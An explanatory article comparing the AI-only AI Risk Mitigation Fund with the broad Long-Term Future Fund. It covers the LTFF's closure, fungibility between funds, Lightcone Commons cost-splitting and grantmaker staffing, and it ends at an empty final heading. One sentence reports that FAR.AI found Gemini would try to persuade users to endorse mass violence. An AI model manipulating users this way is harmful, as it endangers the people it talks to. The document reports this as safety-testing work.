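# AI-only donation funds or broad longtermist funds: the case of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund

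## What were the two funds, and what became of them?

A pooled donation fund collects gifts from many people and pays the money out as grants. After donors choose a fund, its managers read applications or look for projects themselves, then decide which ones to support. A registered charity, known as the host or fiscal sponsor, receives the gifts, issues tax receipts, checks that each grant is lawful and sends the payments. Donors who care about a problem but have no time to compare the people working on it can rely on an expert's choice. However, they have to trust the managers and accept the fund's remit, meaning the range of work it may pay for.

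The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) makes grants only to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the chance that advanced AI systems escape human control or help cause a disaster on a very large scale. It split off in December 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which could also fund work on pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. Largely the same people chose the grants at both funds, so a donor choosing between them was mostly choosing between a narrow remit and a broad one. Donors had this choice until the LTFF closed in August 2026.

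### A broad fund that spent mostly on AI

EA Funds runs donation funds for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In 2017 it opened the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a longtermist fund. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The LTFF's remit, according to the donation page *Long-Term Future Fund*, covered global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics", and the promotion of longtermist ideas.

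The LTFF's first grant was $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new non-profit offering administrative and technical help to researchers (EA Funds, *March 2017*, 2017). The initiative had asked for $50,000, but $14,838 was all the money the fund had. In all of 2020 the LTFF spent $1.4 million (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the sixteen months from January 2022, and *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants worth $5.36 million over the next eleven months. By its closure the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and it gave out about half of that money in those 27 months.

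The grants were small, averaging about $43,000 over the fund's life. The median AI grant was around $25,000, a tenth of the median at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field. One recipient whom Zhang and colleagues singled out, Joshua Clymer, got $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical paper on AI safety. Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI risk, got $121,575 for a year's stipend and expenses. The LTFF had been his first significant funder.

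The LTFF was short of money by then. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of its funds in 2022, and the managers wanted to depend on it less. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023 and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. The acceptance rate, counting applications rejected at first glance, fell from 37% in the earlier report to 19% in the later one.

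It is hard to establish how much of this money went to AI, because EA Funds' *Grants Database* lets readers filter by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by cause. When a reader of the April 2023 report remarked that most of the money seemed to go to AI and asked for figures, a fund manager replied that he had no good breakdown. Rough estimates from outside the fund suggest that AI received perhaps half of the roughly $20 million spent between 2017 and early 2024, and nearly two thirds of the 2023 total ($4.3 million of $6.67 million). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates the 2024 share at about three quarters ($4 million of $5.4 million).

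These figures are rough, and the ARM Fund's website gives a much higher total for the LTFF's AI spending, over $20 million in five years. There is little doubt, though, that the LTFF shifted toward AI. In 2020 it sought new managers with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, and EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) introduced two. In the report that ran to March 2024, the managers highlighted seven grants meant to show a fairly wide range of their work, and six of them concerned AI. The seventh was a $17,000 top-up for an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology, and the manager who evaluated it thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. The LTFF was formally broad and still funded some biosecurity projects, but most of the money it gave in its last years went to AI work.

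### The doubts of 2023 and the launch of the ARM Fund

The managers knew that the fund's spending no longer matched its remit. In October 2023 they advertised for a full-time chair. In the advertisement, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, Linch, calebp and abergal (2023) (the forum names of Linchuan Zhang, Caleb Parikh and Asya Bergal) admitted to "significant strategic confusion". They disagreed about how far the fund should be longtermist rather than simply concerned with catastrophes in the near and medium term, and about whether to concentrate on AI or stay willing to fund work on other dangers such as engineered pandemics. They were also unsure how openly to oppose the interests of the big AI companies, and whether independent researchers were a better choice for funding than established organizations.

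A new chair was supposed to settle these questions, but it seems that nobody from outside was ever hired. By the spring of 2024 the managers had stopped considering new applicants, and Parikh, who already ran EA Funds, was serving as interim chair. In December 2025 a reader, Ryan Carey, asked on the job advertisement whether the managers had decided not to hire anyone, and whether the fund had really granted only $750,000 that year.

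Meanwhile the managers had given the question about AI a practical answer of sorts, by opening a second fund beside the first. They announced it on 27 December 2023 in ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023). The new fund would support three kinds of work:

- technical research, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI model) and methods by which people can supervise systems more capable than themselves;
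- policy, covering both national laws and the rules that companies adopt voluntarily;
- training and recruitment, including grants that let individuals take time to learn the field.

The criteria were much like the LTFF's. The managers wanted a clear account of how a project would reduce risk, were willing to back long shots, and were wary of work that might speed up AI development. An advisory board of senior people, some from Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, was to meet regularly, review how the managers had made past decisions, and help with strategy. Its members could advise on individual grants, but the board had no stated power over them.

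The managers had planned to delay the launch until everything was ready, but they moved it up to the last week of December so that American donors could give before the tax year ended. They asked supporters to tell others privately and not to link to the website in public.

All five grantmakers listed on the ARM Fund's "About" page (Lawrence Chan, Oliver Habryka, Lauro Langosco, Thomas Larsen and Parikh) also co-wrote the LTFF's payout report of March 2024, which lists nine authors. The ARM Fund also relied on the LTFF's track record. A February 2025 copy of its home page, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, states that the fund had not yet made any grants, and shows six that the same people had made at the LTFF. By March 2026 the page still showed those six grants, below an announcement that the fund was "now actively supporting projects", with details to follow. So for more than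 two years the ARM Fund gave donors no published list of its own grants, and offered the LTFF's record as evidence instead.

### Why the LTFF closed

In August 2026 the managers stepped down and the LTFF closed. It no longer takes donations or applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The fund's outgoing head explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, noting that he spoke for himself and that his colleagues might disagree with parts of it.

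One reason was that the managers had other work. Most had always made grants part-time, alongside research or running organizations, and several now had projects they considered more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders consult the same evaluators and share the cost of grants.

Legal friction was another problem. The grants that the outgoing head found most exciting were often awkward for the host, by then the Centre for Effective Altruism, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or funded work close to policy advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the host to legal and reputational risk. Over the years he noticed that he was narrowing what he would consider to fit what the host could comfortably handle. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the Centre, but he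 did not want to keep making it himself.

AI safety had also gained more funders. In 2017 hardly anyone else made grants in the field, but by 2026 others were running large programmes in technical research, policy and career changes, which had been the LTFF's main areas. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory compiled in the summer of 2026, lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation as going from nothing to $250 million, and the LTFF at $3 million, though many of its figures are best guesses.

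The managers did not blame the LTFF's broad remit for bad grants or give it as a reason for closing the fund, so the closure is not evidence against broad funds in general. They also did not hand the name to a new team. The outgoing head thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that successors should earn their own reputation.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three quarters, roughly $2.8 million, to spend on existing LTFF applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched at the same time with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head and Parikh as an adviser. This money let the new fund start making grants without raising money first.

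Like the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund makes small, early grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, and anyone can apply at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, most of the money will go towards reducing catastrophic risk from AI, through technical research, policy work, forecasting, advocacy and training. A minority may go to other consequences of AI, such as the possible sentience of digital minds. Biosecurity and nuclear work qualifies only where it involves AI, for example where an AI model could help someone design a pathogen. EA Funds sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them. The fund received a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money, even though it mostly cannot pay for the pandemic work that some LTFF donors may have had in mind.

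### Where the ARM Fund stands now

The ARM Fund continued after its parent, the LTFF, closed. In the closing announcement, the LTFF's outgoing head wrote that some of the managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the ARM Fund, and he named it among the funders in the first Lightcone Commons round. The fund has no open call for applications, but it appears to take donations. In April 2026, its page on the giving platform Every.org, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, had a working appeal and a "Donate" button.

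It is less clear which charity legally receives the money. As late as May 2026, the ARM Fund told donors on its website that their gifts went to Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and Britain that long hosted effective altruist projects, and that the money was restricted to the ARM Fund. The Every.org page is inconsistent. According to its small print, Every.org passes gifts to Effective Ventures' American charity without any binding restriction, but a line further down lists the host as Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that Habryka co-founded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $530,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn to the ARM Fund, with "Centre for Effective Altruism USA Inc." as the receiving charity. That is most likely an older legal name of Effective Ventures' American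 charity.

Lightcone is the better guess for the fund's current host. Effective Ventures has been spinning off its projects. The LTFF was already leaving in March 2024, and Open Philanthropy lists two grants from that May, totaling $1.45 million, to pay for separating the Centre for Effective Altruism from Effective Ventures. Lightcone does host other projects, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists it as the receiving charity for several independent ones. The ARM Fund's website is also slow to be updated, and the May 2026 copy still lists Chan at ARC Evals, which was renamed METR in 2023. None of this confirms that Lightcone is the host. Anyone planning a large gift should ask the fund which charity will receive it and whether the restriction to AI work is binding.

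The staff list has the same weakness, because the five names on the website date from around the launch and neither the fund nor the closing announcement gives a newer list. Habryka and Parikh seem the most likely to still be involved, judging by their part in Lightcone Commons and the LTFF's last months.

### Broad funds still open to donors

With the LTFF gone, EA Funds no longer offers a broad longtermist fund, so donors who want one have to look elsewhere. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which can support work on AI, international security and other catastrophic threats. It too has been spending on AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, together worth over $1 million, for testing advanced models and for protecting and coordinating the institutions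 that govern them. One grant went to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit whose coordination groups cover biosecurity as well as AI policy.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises very large donors, but anyone can give to its Emerging Challenges Fund. That fund covers global catastrophic risks from emerging technology, including AI, and raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Longview also has a public fund solely for nuclear weapons policy, one of the causes that the Transformative AI Fund has largely given up.

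## Does it matter which fund receives the money?

The ARM Fund spends every gift on AI, while a broad fund spends part of its money on other causes. A donor who cares only about AI presumably wants to increase the total amount of AI work. Whether the ARM Fund is the better choice for that donor depends on how the broad fund responds when the ARM Fund has more money.

Suppose an AI safety researcher asks both funds for $50,000. If the ARM Fund pays, the broad fund can spend its $50,000 on the next application, which might be about pandemics. The gift to the ARM Fund would then, in effect, have paid for pandemic work. Economists call money fungible to the degree that a gift for one purpose frees other money for different purposes, so that total spending on the first purpose rises by less than the gift.

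According to an April 2025 copy of its *About* page, the ARM Fund expected some of its applicants to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) as well. It warned donors that their gifts would therefore probably free up some of the LTFF's money.

### Why the LTFF refused earmarked gifts

Donors to the LTFF sometimes wanted to earmark their gifts for one kind of work. The October 2023 job advertisement by Linch and colleagues describes an imaginary day in the life of the fund's future chair, in which a donor wants her next gift to go only to AI governance. The chair explains that the LTFF can't feasibly take gifts for one area "without funging", and that an alternative system would not be worth the overhead. The donor is left to decide whether to give to the LTFF anyway or directly to an organization like the Centre for the Governance of AI.

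If the managers already plan to spend $500,000 on AI governance, they can put her $20,000 toward that and spend $20,000 of unrestricted money elsewhere. Her restriction changes nothing unless restricted gifts total more than the managers already wanted to spend on governance.

Less than three months later, the same team launched the ARM Fund, which earmarks donations for AI risk under its own name and website. Separate accounts guarantee that the ARM Fund's money goes to AI, but the managers can still respond by spending the LTFF's money differently.

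The question came up again in late 2024, when a reader named Jason asked whether the LTFF had considered sub-funds for the different gaps it was trying to fill. He pointed out that donors who valued those areas differently from the managers had to accept the managers' split, and might think less of the LTFF as a result. He also gave the best reason to think sub-funds would change nothing: if enough other donors let the managers allocate their money, the managers can use it to offset the choices of donors who pick a sub-fund.

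Replying for the fund, Linchuan Zhang said that most donors, including the fairly big ones, seemed to want to defer. He had once suggested letting donors keep their money out of anonymous grants, but had run into the same difficulty, because if half the money carried that restriction, the managers could make more anonymous grants from the other half. He didn't think this ruled out sub-funds, especially if most of the money ended up in them.

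### How much of a gift reaches AI?

A simple model illustrates how much "most of the money" could be. It uses invented budgets and assumes that the broad fund's managers know exactly what the AI-only fund is doing.

Let the AI-only fund hold an amount *a* and the broad fund an amount *b*. The broad fund's managers want a share *s* of the combined total to go to AI. The AI-only fund spends *a* on AI, and the broad fund adds enough to bring AI spending up to *s*(*a* + *b*). As long as *a* is smaller than that target, a gift to either fund raises AI spending by *s* times the gift.

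Suppose the AI-only fund has $1 million, the broad fund has $4 million, and the managers want 90% of the total to go to AI. AI then gets $4.5 million, of which $3.5 million comes from the broad fund, and other causes get $500,000. If someone gives $100,000 to the AI-only fund, the total rises to $5.1 million and the target for AI rises to $4.59 million. The AI-only fund spends $1.1 million, so the broad fund cuts its AI spending to $3.49 million and gives the $10,000 it saves to other causes. If the donor gives the $100,000 to the broad fund instead, its managers spend $90,000 of it on AI and $10,000 on other causes, which leads to the same totals.

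The choice of fund starts to matter a great deal once the AI-only fund alone spends more on AI than the managers want spent in total. The broad fund has then moved all of its money to other causes and has nothing left to shift, so any further gift to the AI-only fund goes wholly to AI, and a small gift to the broad fund goes wholly to other causes. This happens when *a* passes *sb*/(1 − *s*). With $4 million in the broad fund and a 90% target, the AI-only fund would need $36 million to get there.

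A fund for a less favoured cause could be much smaller and still change the split between causes. If the same managers wanted a tenth of all the money to go to biosecurity, a biosecurity-only fund would need only about $444,000 beside the $4 million to reach that share. Restricting gifts therefore works best for causes the managers would otherwise give little to. AI was the cause they favoured most, so an AI-only fund is an odd choice if the aim is to change the split.

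The other extreme is a broad fund whose managers ignore the AI-only fund and always spend 90% of their budget on AI. A $100,000 gift to the AI-only fund then adds $100,000 to AI spending, while the same gift to the broad fund adds $90,000. Real managers probably fall between these extremes, and the table covers a few cases below the switching point. "Half" means that the broad fund makes half the shift needed to fully offset the AI-only fund's spending.

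| Share the managers want for AI | Do they adjust? | AI gains from $100,000 to the AI-only fund | AI gains from $100,000 to the broad fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Fully | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 90% | Half | $95,000 | $90,000 |
| 90% | Not at all | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 75% | Fully | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 75% | Half | $87,500 | $75,000 |
| 75% | Not at all | $100,000 | $75,000 |

Even with no adjustment, choosing the AI-only fund can increase the money going to AI only by the share of the gift that the broad fund would have spent on other causes. By a rough outside estimate, the LTFF spent three quarters of its 2024 money on AI, so on a gift of $100,000 the increase would be at most about $25,000. If the LTFF had spent only a tenth of its money on AI, the increase could have been as much as $90,000.

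### Did the managers really adjust?

The managers of each fund could certainly know what the other was supporting, because the ARM Fund and the LTFF shared most of their decision-makers. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, named Caleb Parikh as both managing director of the ARM Fund and head of the LTFF.

Timing is a bigger problem for the model, which assumes that both funds spend what they have. As of February 2025 the ARM Fund had made no grants, so for more than a year its money funded no applicant whom the LTFF would otherwise have funded. The LTFF's managers might have changed their own grantmaking because they knew the ARM Fund would soon make grants, but there is no public sign that they did.

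It is also doubtful that they had a target share. In the 2023 advertisement they admitted to disagreeing about how far to concentrate on AI. The advertisement describes an imaginary chair scoring a research proposal and putting it to a vote of the managers, with no mention of a budget for each cause. If they ranked applications and funded the best until the money ran out, *s* should be the AI share of the projects just below the cutoff, which may differ from the AI share of everything the fund paid for. If the next few projects in line were all about AI, a gift to either fund would have gone entirely to AI. If the best rejected application was about vaccines, even a gift to the ARM Fund might have paid for vaccines. Nobody outside the fund can see that list, so the average share is at best a rough guess of *s*.

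By July 2026, it made little difference which fund a donor chose. Habryka described both that month as focusing "almost exclusively" on steering the development of AI, with the LTFF making an occasional grant on something like engineered pandemics. He said both would also fund less direct work, such as building up the effective altruist and AI safety communities, or voting reform in the United States. A donor who chose the ARM Fund to support only technical AI research therefore had less assurance of doing so than the fund's name suggests.

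The LTFF's closure ended this overlap, apart from the money it had left to spend. Donors making new gifts are now choosing between the ARM Fund and funds that other people run. The Transformative AI Fund has a new full-time team, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, and its head previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. With Parikh as an adviser, some information will still pass between that fund and the ARM Fund. Founders Pledge and Longview still run broad funds, and their own staff may not know what the ARM Fund is about to fund.

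Separate staff make it less likely that anyone offsets a gift on purpose, but applicants still cause some offsetting. A researcher who needs $50,000 and gets it from the ARM Fund has no reason to keep asking Longview. Longview would then spend the money on its next-best project, which for a broad fund could easily be one on nuclear weapons or pandemics.

### Evidence from foreign aid

Economists have tried to measure this kind of offsetting in foreign aid, where a donor country might pay for clinics and the government receiving the money might cut its own health budget. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider, Gubbins and colleagues, 2010) used regressions on International Monetary Fund and World Health Organization data from 1995 to 2006 to estimate how governments' own health spending changed with the amount of health aid. For each extra dollar of aid that went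 to a government, its own health spending fell by between $0.43 and $1.14, depending on the estimate. Government health spending rose with aid that went to non-governmental organizations.

That would mean governments offset much or all of the aid. However, *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) reanalyzed the data and found that the result depended on how outlying and missing figures were treated. Spending data from poor countries are patchy, and aid often goes to places where health budgets are already in trouble, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

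The size of this effect does not carry over to two donation funds, because governments spend most of their money on things other than health. If a government wanted to keep health at a tenth of its budget and adjusted fully, it would offset 90 cents of every dollar of health aid. A broad fund that wants 90% of the two funds' combined money to go to AI would offset only 10 cents of each dollar given to an AI-only fund. The lower estimate, 43 cents, would mean that such a government made about half of the full adjustment. A broad fund that did the same would offset about 5 cents.

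Aid that went through a government's own budget seems to have been easier to offset than aid that went around it. If that difference is real, it is useful for comparing donation funds. The ARM Fund and the LTFF were close to the case of aid through the budget, because the same people controlled both funds' budgets. An AI-only fund with its own managers is closer to aid that goes around the budget.

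### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Funders who want to support the same projects also face the problem of who pays first. Investors like to be early because they get a bigger stake for their money. In philanthropy, as Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts it, "everyone wants to be last", because a funder who waits may find that others have already paid, which frees its own money for things only it cares about. If everyone waits, good projects run out of money even though several funders like them.

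Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, deals with this by making funders share the cost under a fixed rule. Each funder ranks the projects it would pay for and states how much it would give each one before moving on to the next. It can also rank evaluators, who study the applications and make their own rankings, and let them direct part of its budget. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. If one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

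Suppose two funders, with budgets of $2 million and $10 million, both want to fund a $120,000 project and split the cost in proportion to their budgets. The smaller funder pays $20,000 and the larger one pays $100,000. If donors then give the smaller funder another $500,000, its share rises to $24,000 and the larger funder's falls to $96,000. The project still gets $120,000, and the larger funder has $4,000 more for its next project.

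These rules make money fungible between funders with quite different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who planned to be the largest funder in the first round, gives most of his money to work on AI, but Habryka notes that his past grants have also gone to longevity research and to advocacy for the legal rights of rivers. A gift to the ARM Fund could free a little of his money for projects like those. If all the funders ranked projects identically, it wouldn't matter who received the gift, because the extra money would pay for the next project on everyone's list. The ARM Fund has the most control over the gift when it backs projects that no other funder wants.

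Funders still have a reason to let others pay under this rule. In the example above, the smaller funder could leave the $120,000 project off its list, let the larger one cover it all, and keep its $20,000. The platform makes this harder because the others can respond whenever a funder changes its budget or ranking, and the round closes only when all of them approve their final allocations. If they keep making changes without reaching agreement, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Funders who commit and then fail to pay within two months can never take part again. Lightcone calls the splitting rule imperfect but good enough.

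For the first round Habryka gave a tentative list of funders:

- Jaan Tallinn, $10 million, on condition that others put in another $10 million;
- Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving has long helped distribute, about $5 million;
- two anonymous donors, at least $3 million and at least $2 million;
- the LTFF and the ARM Fund, about $2 million each;
- Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller, about $300,000 between them.

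That adds up to a little over $24 million, near the top of the $15–25 million that Habryka expected the round to give out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the evaluators, put the figure at about $20 million in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Under the planned budgets, the ARM Fund would pay about 8% of the cost of any project that every funder wanted. With $2 million each, the ARM Fund and the LTFF were also well short of the point where the choice between them would start to matter in the model, provided the managers wanted more than half of the combined money to go to AI.

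The platform charges 5% on top of the grants, 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluators, with discounts for very large funders. On $2 million of grants, the full fee would be $100,000. The ARM Fund has promised to pass on all of each donation except payment-processing charges and says it raises money for overheads separately, so it would have to pay the platform's fee from that money too. The fee may be lower in practice, because a fund that brings its own staff as evaluators can arrange to have the 2% waived or paid to itself. Parikh and Habryka, two of the ARM Fund's grantmakers, were both on the list of evaluators, so they could also direct money that was not donated to the ARM Fund.

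Most individual donors can't join the platform directly, because it is for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka also wants new funders to think they are fairly likely to distribute at least $50,000 in the coming round. Other donors can take part indirectly by giving to a fund such as the ARM Fund.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and by 14 November Lightcone Commons had settled the grants and announced a report on them. The budgets above are July plans, which funders could change until the end. The LTFF's budget may well have grown, since its managers still had about $2.8 million to spend after it closed.

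Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that funders decide whether to publish their grants, and that evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings and how much of each recommendation was filled. A list of the ARM Fund's grants would not tell its donors what their money changed, because some of those projects would have got the same amount from other funders. But the platform's software can recalculate who pays for what whenever a budget changes, so the ARM Fund could rerun the round with $100,000 less in its account and show donors which projects would have lost money.

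## Does a fund that covers only AI choose better grants?

Even if money moves freely between funds, some managers pick better projects than others. Supporters of AI-only funds expect specialists to pick better. An AI-only fund can choose all its managers for their knowledge of AI, and those managers never have to decide whether a vaccine project is a better use of $50,000 than a paper on interpretability, though supporters of broad funds think that comparison is worth making.

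### What specialists might do better

Most people who apply for small, early grants have little finished work to show, so managers have to rely heavily on their judgement. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, in a copy from February 2026, explains how the fund uses that judgement. One grantmaker studies each application, writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from -5 to +5. The other managers can read the assessment and add their own scores. If the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, the fund approves the grant, subject to legal checks that almost all approved applications pass.

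This rule could cause problems for a broad fund. Suppose its only biologist gives a vaccine project +5, while three AI researchers see nothing wrong with it but can't tell how good it is, and give it +1 each. The average is +2, so the project isn't funded. The AI researchers could leave the scoring to her, but then a single person decides. A fund staffed by AI specialists has this problem less often, although it will still reject a project that one specialist loves and the rest find dull.

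Fund managers also get to know the applicants over time. EA Funds argues that managers who have read thousands of applications and tracked the outcomes know a field and its people better than most individual donors can. They notice gaps, make introductions, and can warn grantees about what usually goes wrong. Managers of an AI-only fund should learn faster, because every application they read is about the same field.

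The LTFF already had much of this advantage. Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2024), wrote in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that its rotating part-time managers always included several people who knew AI safety well, usually some who worked in it. The ARM Fund's team was also at the LTFF when it made one of the grants it is proudest of, for Robert Miles's videos. Other funders at the time doubted the value of explaining AI risk outside academic papers and dense blog posts, so a broad remit did not stop the team from spotting a good grant that others doubted.

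Specialists can also seek out projects. When a reader asked in late 2024 how the ARM Fund differed from the LTFF, given the overlap in people and scope, Caleb Parikh replied that the main difference so far was active grantmaking. The ARM Fund had sought out projects, for example to bring more people into information security for AI, while the LTFF mostly chose among the applications it received. He said the ARM Fund had done a few things reasonably well, but its active grants had been opportunistic and it had not yet found an approach it could scale up.

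Information security is well suited to active grantmaking, since a field with so few people won't produce many applications. But Linch, writing at almost the same time, used Parikh's work on information security as an example of what the LTFF could expand with more money. It seems that Parikh brought the active grantmaking, and that either fund could have paid for it.

Active grantmaking also limits managers to projects they have already thought of. EA Funds chose open applications for the Transformative AI Fund because it expects a meaningful share of the fund's best grants to be ones its staff "wouldn't have known to solicit." So a fund can specialize in AI and still rely on open applications.

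The ARM Fund and the LTFF had the same managers working under two remits, so comparing their grants is a poor test of specialization. Specialization is supposed to help by changing who the managers are and what they spend their time learning, and both were the same across the two funds. If the ARM Fund's grants had turned out better, the cause might have been active grantmaking, luck, or the absence of biosecurity projects. Parikh expected the staffs to become much more distinct within months, though he made no commitment, and in July 2026 he was still running both funds.

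### What a broad remit is good for

A manager with a broad remit can fund the vaccine project when it is better than the next AI project. Linch also defended the LTFF as a place for work that doesn't fit other funders. Its managers would read any proposal with a plausible case that it might be really good for the long-term future, and so they had funded some "rather odd projects". Many other funders made only large grants, stuck to established research areas, or opened applications for short periods. The LTFF could also support a field after a big funder left it for reasons other than expected impact, as Open Philanthropy had recently done.

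When a reader asked for examples of grants that Open Philanthropy would avoid for fear of bad publicity, Habryka's guesses included a right-leaning AI think tank, campaigns to pause or stop AI development, research on digital sentience, programmes for high-school students, and new work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first two are about AI, and the Transformative AI Fund accepts work on digital sentience, so these three need a funder that tolerates controversy more than one with a broad remit. A broad remit matters more for a grant like the one to Bostrom, whose work could be on any topic.

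The LTFF was free to fund work outside AI, and its early grants were varied. In April 2019 it backed a one-day biosecurity summit for the Bay Area biotech industry and a Harvard researcher studying the psychology of longtermism (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By its last years, most of the money went to AI.

That shift could mean the managers compared the causes and kept favoring AI, in which case donors got the comparison a broad fund is meant to provide. It could also mean biologists had stopped applying, or nobody on the team could recognize a good biosecurity project. The LTFF published no comparison that would show which explanation is right. EA Funds gave both kinds of reason for leaving most biosecurity and nuclear work out of its new fund. When the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for someone to lead a new version of the LTFF in 2026, it was still asking candidates what role,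 "if any", risks unrelated to AI should play.

The grants of Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund are a useful check, because other people choose them. Founders Pledge put its five AI grants of early 2026 into these projects:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organizations |
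| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the same office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

An AI-only fund could have made all five grants, and they look like the work of people who follow AI closely. The two largest testing grants had a deadline, since the EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and lacked the capacity to run the tests itself. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly to do so. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Sammy Martin, the Founders Pledge researcher who described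 the grants, has a master's degree in AI and had previously worked on AI misuse, so a broad fund can also hire a specialist and have him focus on AI.

The same fund also gave $250,000 to Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, to help launch talks between the United States, Russia and China on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. This grant would not obviously fit the scope of an AI-only fund.

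Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund spread its money more widely still. Of about $1.29 million in new grants that Longview Philanthropy listed for 2024, $733,000 went to six European organizations working on the EU's AI Act. Another $260,000, a fifth of the total, went to promoting non-nuclear deterrence and to unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. The fund is also closing. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, it no longer accepts donations and will make its last grants in late 2026. Longview's explanation is that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention and that it is better placed to advise major donors. Longview is keeping its nuclear fund, and Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private AI-only fund that supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. This is some evidence that a broad fund takes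 a lot of attention to run well, though Longview's stated reason is at least as much about small donors as about many causes.

### Practitioners or full-time grantmakers?

The sharpest disagreement of 2026 was about how fund managers should spend their time, which is a separate question from whether a fund should cover only AI. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh argued that grantmakers should spend most of their time doing the kind of work they fund, such as technical research, policy or running an organization, and the rest on grants.

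Parikh reasoned that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work of building organizations or doing research. Few people understand an area deeply without years of experience in it, and without that understanding it is hard to back a promising idea that other people look down on. Full-time grantmakers also find it harder to change direction, because of past commitments and because they must make a special effort to learn what a practitioner runs into every day. With large new sums on the way from employees of AI companies, he thought the field needed to get better at noticing neglected considerations and acting on them, and that hours of evaluation were not the main shortage.

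EA Funds is relying on a full-time team, and its argument for doing so is largely practical. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and someone who can't get an answer in time may take a safe job or start a PhD instead. Answering applicants quickly year-round requires staff who aren't also running something else. Parikh himself agreed that small grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism benefit greatly from dedicated staff.

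EA Funds also cites its Animal Welfare Fund, whose success it attributes mainly to Karolina Sarek taking a full-time role and hiring a strong team. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that the fund grew from about $3 million to $10 million in one year under full-time leadership, and it expected tens of millions more in 2026. This is good evidence that a full-time leader can raise money and build a team. It is much weaker evidence that the grants got better, and no evidence that a full-time manager can tell a good interpretability proposal from a bad one.

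The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, has experience outside grantmaking, having co-founded an organization and worked on AI in venture capital. Such experience becomes outdated, though, so Parikh's objection would apply to Lundin more strongly in five years than it does now.

It would count against Parikh's view if the full-time team made several good early grants that practitioners had seen and turned down, or if practitioners scoring old applications without knowing the outcomes did no better than generalists. EA Funds should worry if its replies are still slow after a year, or if most of its grants are ones that any other AI funder would have made. Nobody seems to have published either kind of comparison. EA Funds also replaced the staff, went full-time and narrowed the remit all at once, so comparing the full-time team's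 record with the LTFF's won't show which change made it better or worse.

### What outside evaluators found

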